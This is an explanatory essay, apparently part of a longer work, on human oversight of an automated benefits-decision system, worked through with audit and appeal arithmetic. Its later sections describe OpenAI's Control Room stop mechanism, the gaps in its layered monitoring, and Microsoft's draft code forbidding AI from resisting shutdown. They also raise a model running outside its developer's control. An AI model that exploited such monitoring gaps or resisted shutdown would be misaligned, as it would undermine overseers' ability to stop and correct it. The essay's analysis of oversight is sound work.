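An officer who reviews a refusal has no reason to require a clear and obvious error before changing it. That standard protects the view a referee has formed of an incident, and here no person has formed one. But officers should not always follow their own opinion. Suppose they get 2% of claims wrong, the system gets 1% wrong, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 claims, only the officer would be right in 98 and only the system in 198. The system would be right in about two-thirds of their disagreements, so officers who always overruled it would introduce more errors than they corrected.

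An officer who disagrees with the system on a question of fact should therefore point to the document it missed or misread. If there is no such document, a second officer should decide the claim without seeing the first answer. Requiring a document could block valid objections when the agency has lost it or the applicant never had it, so a written reason would have to be enough to get the second opinion.

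### Appeals and audits

Suppose the system refuses 3,000 claims a day, of which 60 should have succeeded. The other 40 of the day's 100 mistakes are grants, which nobody appeals. If 30% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and all of them win, appeals correct 18 of the 100 mistakes. If 5% of the rightly refused claimants also appeal, the agency has 165 appeals a day, which take about 83 hours at half an hour each.

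Unlike a baseball team, a claimant should not have a limited number of appeals, because a second wrong refusal can do as much harm as the first. The agency also has to decide what happens while people wait. As Almog and colleagues point out, correcting a decision does not always undo its consequences, and back pay does not help someone who has already lost their home. Continuing an existing benefit until the appeal ends would prevent some of this harm. It would also encourage weak appeals and leave some unsuccessful claimants owing money, so the agency would need to hear these appeals quickly.

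Random audits can find mistakes that nobody appeals against. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen decisions are all correct is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An audit of 300 decisions will therefore include at least one mistake about 95% of the time.

Sampling a mistake only helps if the auditor recognises it. If seeing the system's answer first made auditors overlook 30% of its mistakes, the chance of finding at least one would fall to about 88%. Auditors should therefore decide each claim before they see what the system did. At 15 minutes a claim, this takes 75 hours of auditors' time a day.

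At the error rates above, auditors would disagree with the system about nine times a day, and the auditor would be wrong in six of those cases. A second officer has to check the disagreements before anyone counts them as system errors, which takes about two more hours. Without that check, the audit would make the system look about three times as inaccurate as it is.

Measuring the error rate also takes more audited decisions than finding one mistake. If a day's audit of 300 decisions turns up three mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 2.9%. After 20 working days, the agency would have audited 6,000 decisions, and if 60 of them were wrong, the range would narrow to about 0.75% to 1.25%. The daily audit can reveal a sudden breakdown, but the agency needs a month of results to tell whether an update has made the system slightly worse.

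Rare faults are harder to find. If a new fault affects ten claims a day, or 0.1%, a day's audit has a 26% chance of including an affected claim. Reaching 95% would take ten days, by which time the fault would have affected 100 people. The agency could find it sooner by auditing a larger share of claims from groups where faults seem likely, such as self-employed applicants, and weighting the results, but it would then be slower to notice faults among everyone else.

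### Who answers for each failure

Each part of the design needs an owner, and that should be the person who can prevent it from failing, not simply whoever handled the claim last.

| Feature | Staff time a day | Who answers if it fails | What that person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status signal | 7 hours for a duty officer | Head of operations | Hold claims and halt the system |
| Message format | 4 hours | Software manager | Change the form without waiting for the supplier |
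| Separate questions for judgement | 125 hours | Head of casework | Take a question away from the system |
| Threshold for refusing or overruling | No separate time | Policy director | Change the threshold |
| Appeals | 83 hours | Head of appeals | Order a payment immediately |
| Random audits | 77 hours | Chief auditor | Suspend any type of decision |

The agency would put a person's name beside each post. If the income database failed without an alert, the head of operations would have to explain the failure, even if an officer had confirmed some of the wrong payments. Naming people can backfire, because an owner without the power in the last column is just someone to blame, and an owner who expects punishment may hide a fault. The contract should also require the supplier to report its own faults and explain why its software let one operator's slip reach the public.

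The design needs 42 officers working about 296 hours a day in total. If the system stopped, they could decide about 1,180 claims a day by hand, or roughly one in nine. The agency would need a rule for breakdowns, such as continuing existing payments and deciding only urgent new claims. The officers would at least be in practice, because judgement cases, appeals and audits require them to decide claims themselves. Wimbledon had no comparable group once it stopped using line judges.

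### How AI developers stop and review their own systems

OpenAI has built something similar to the status signal and stop button for its own research. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which OpenAI's research models produce output, including training, testing and data processing. A model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a job is stopped. The monitoring software sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The stop can be delayed because this software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

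If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, OpenAI's software refuses every request that depends on it until service returns. At Wimbledon, by contrast, silence from the tracking system meant "play on". Refusing requests is a safer default for research on powerful models, where a false alarm delays some work. The benefits agency could not fully copy this, because stopping every payment would harm the people it serves. Article 14 requires a halt in a "safe state", and what is safe depends on what the system does.

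The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, so they exclude the time needed to notice the problem. In August 2026, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. The whole process could therefore take an hour, and the final halt would be about 1% of that. It may be faster now, since 凤凰网 reports that the monitoring can pause a job directly when the risk is high enough. But if people still have to investigate, speeding up the investigation would save much more time than making the halt instantaneous.

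OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases is the reverse of football's. A VAR who is unsure leaves the referee's decision alone, while OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show that the alert is false. Both rules can be right because mistakes have different consequences in the two settings. OpenAI loses some research time if it pauses by mistake, but a missed break-in could be very serious.

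The company deals with volume by having software do most of the checking. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It has a similar weakness to a challenge system, since the later stages examine only what an earlier stage has flagged. Checking a random sample of unflagged activity would show how much the first detectors miss.

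OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The company also prepares safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a model is safe enough. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the same announcement, adds that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet.

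Like certification and pre-match tests in tennis, these reviews cannot replace monitoring during use. But in tennis, a body separate from the suppliers certifies the systems. A developer that reviews its own model knows more about it than any outsider but also has more to lose from a delay.

There is some evidence that OpenAI will accept such delays. In August 2026, it said it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. It described "great cost and delays" from the new security work. An organisation's power to stop is more credible when it has used that power and can show what it gave up.

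Microsoft's draft code of conduct instead concerns how the model itself behaves. It would require the company's AI never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways that people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The AI would also have to treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if the breach let it finish its task. The aim is to remove a reason for breaking the rules.

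The code is not yet in use. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft is consulting the public and plans to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026, which will guide its models from 2027.

Hawk-Eye doesn't need a rule requiring it to accept being switched off. The code is closer to the rules for players, who can decide whether to comply, and umpires enforce those rules. Control Room gives a developer a similar second defence, because the software blocks a stopped job's requests whether or not the model would have complied with shutdown. This only works for models running on computers the developer controls. If a model could run elsewhere, whether it would stop when told to would matter much more, and the developer would have to test that in conditions the model could not distinguish from real work.
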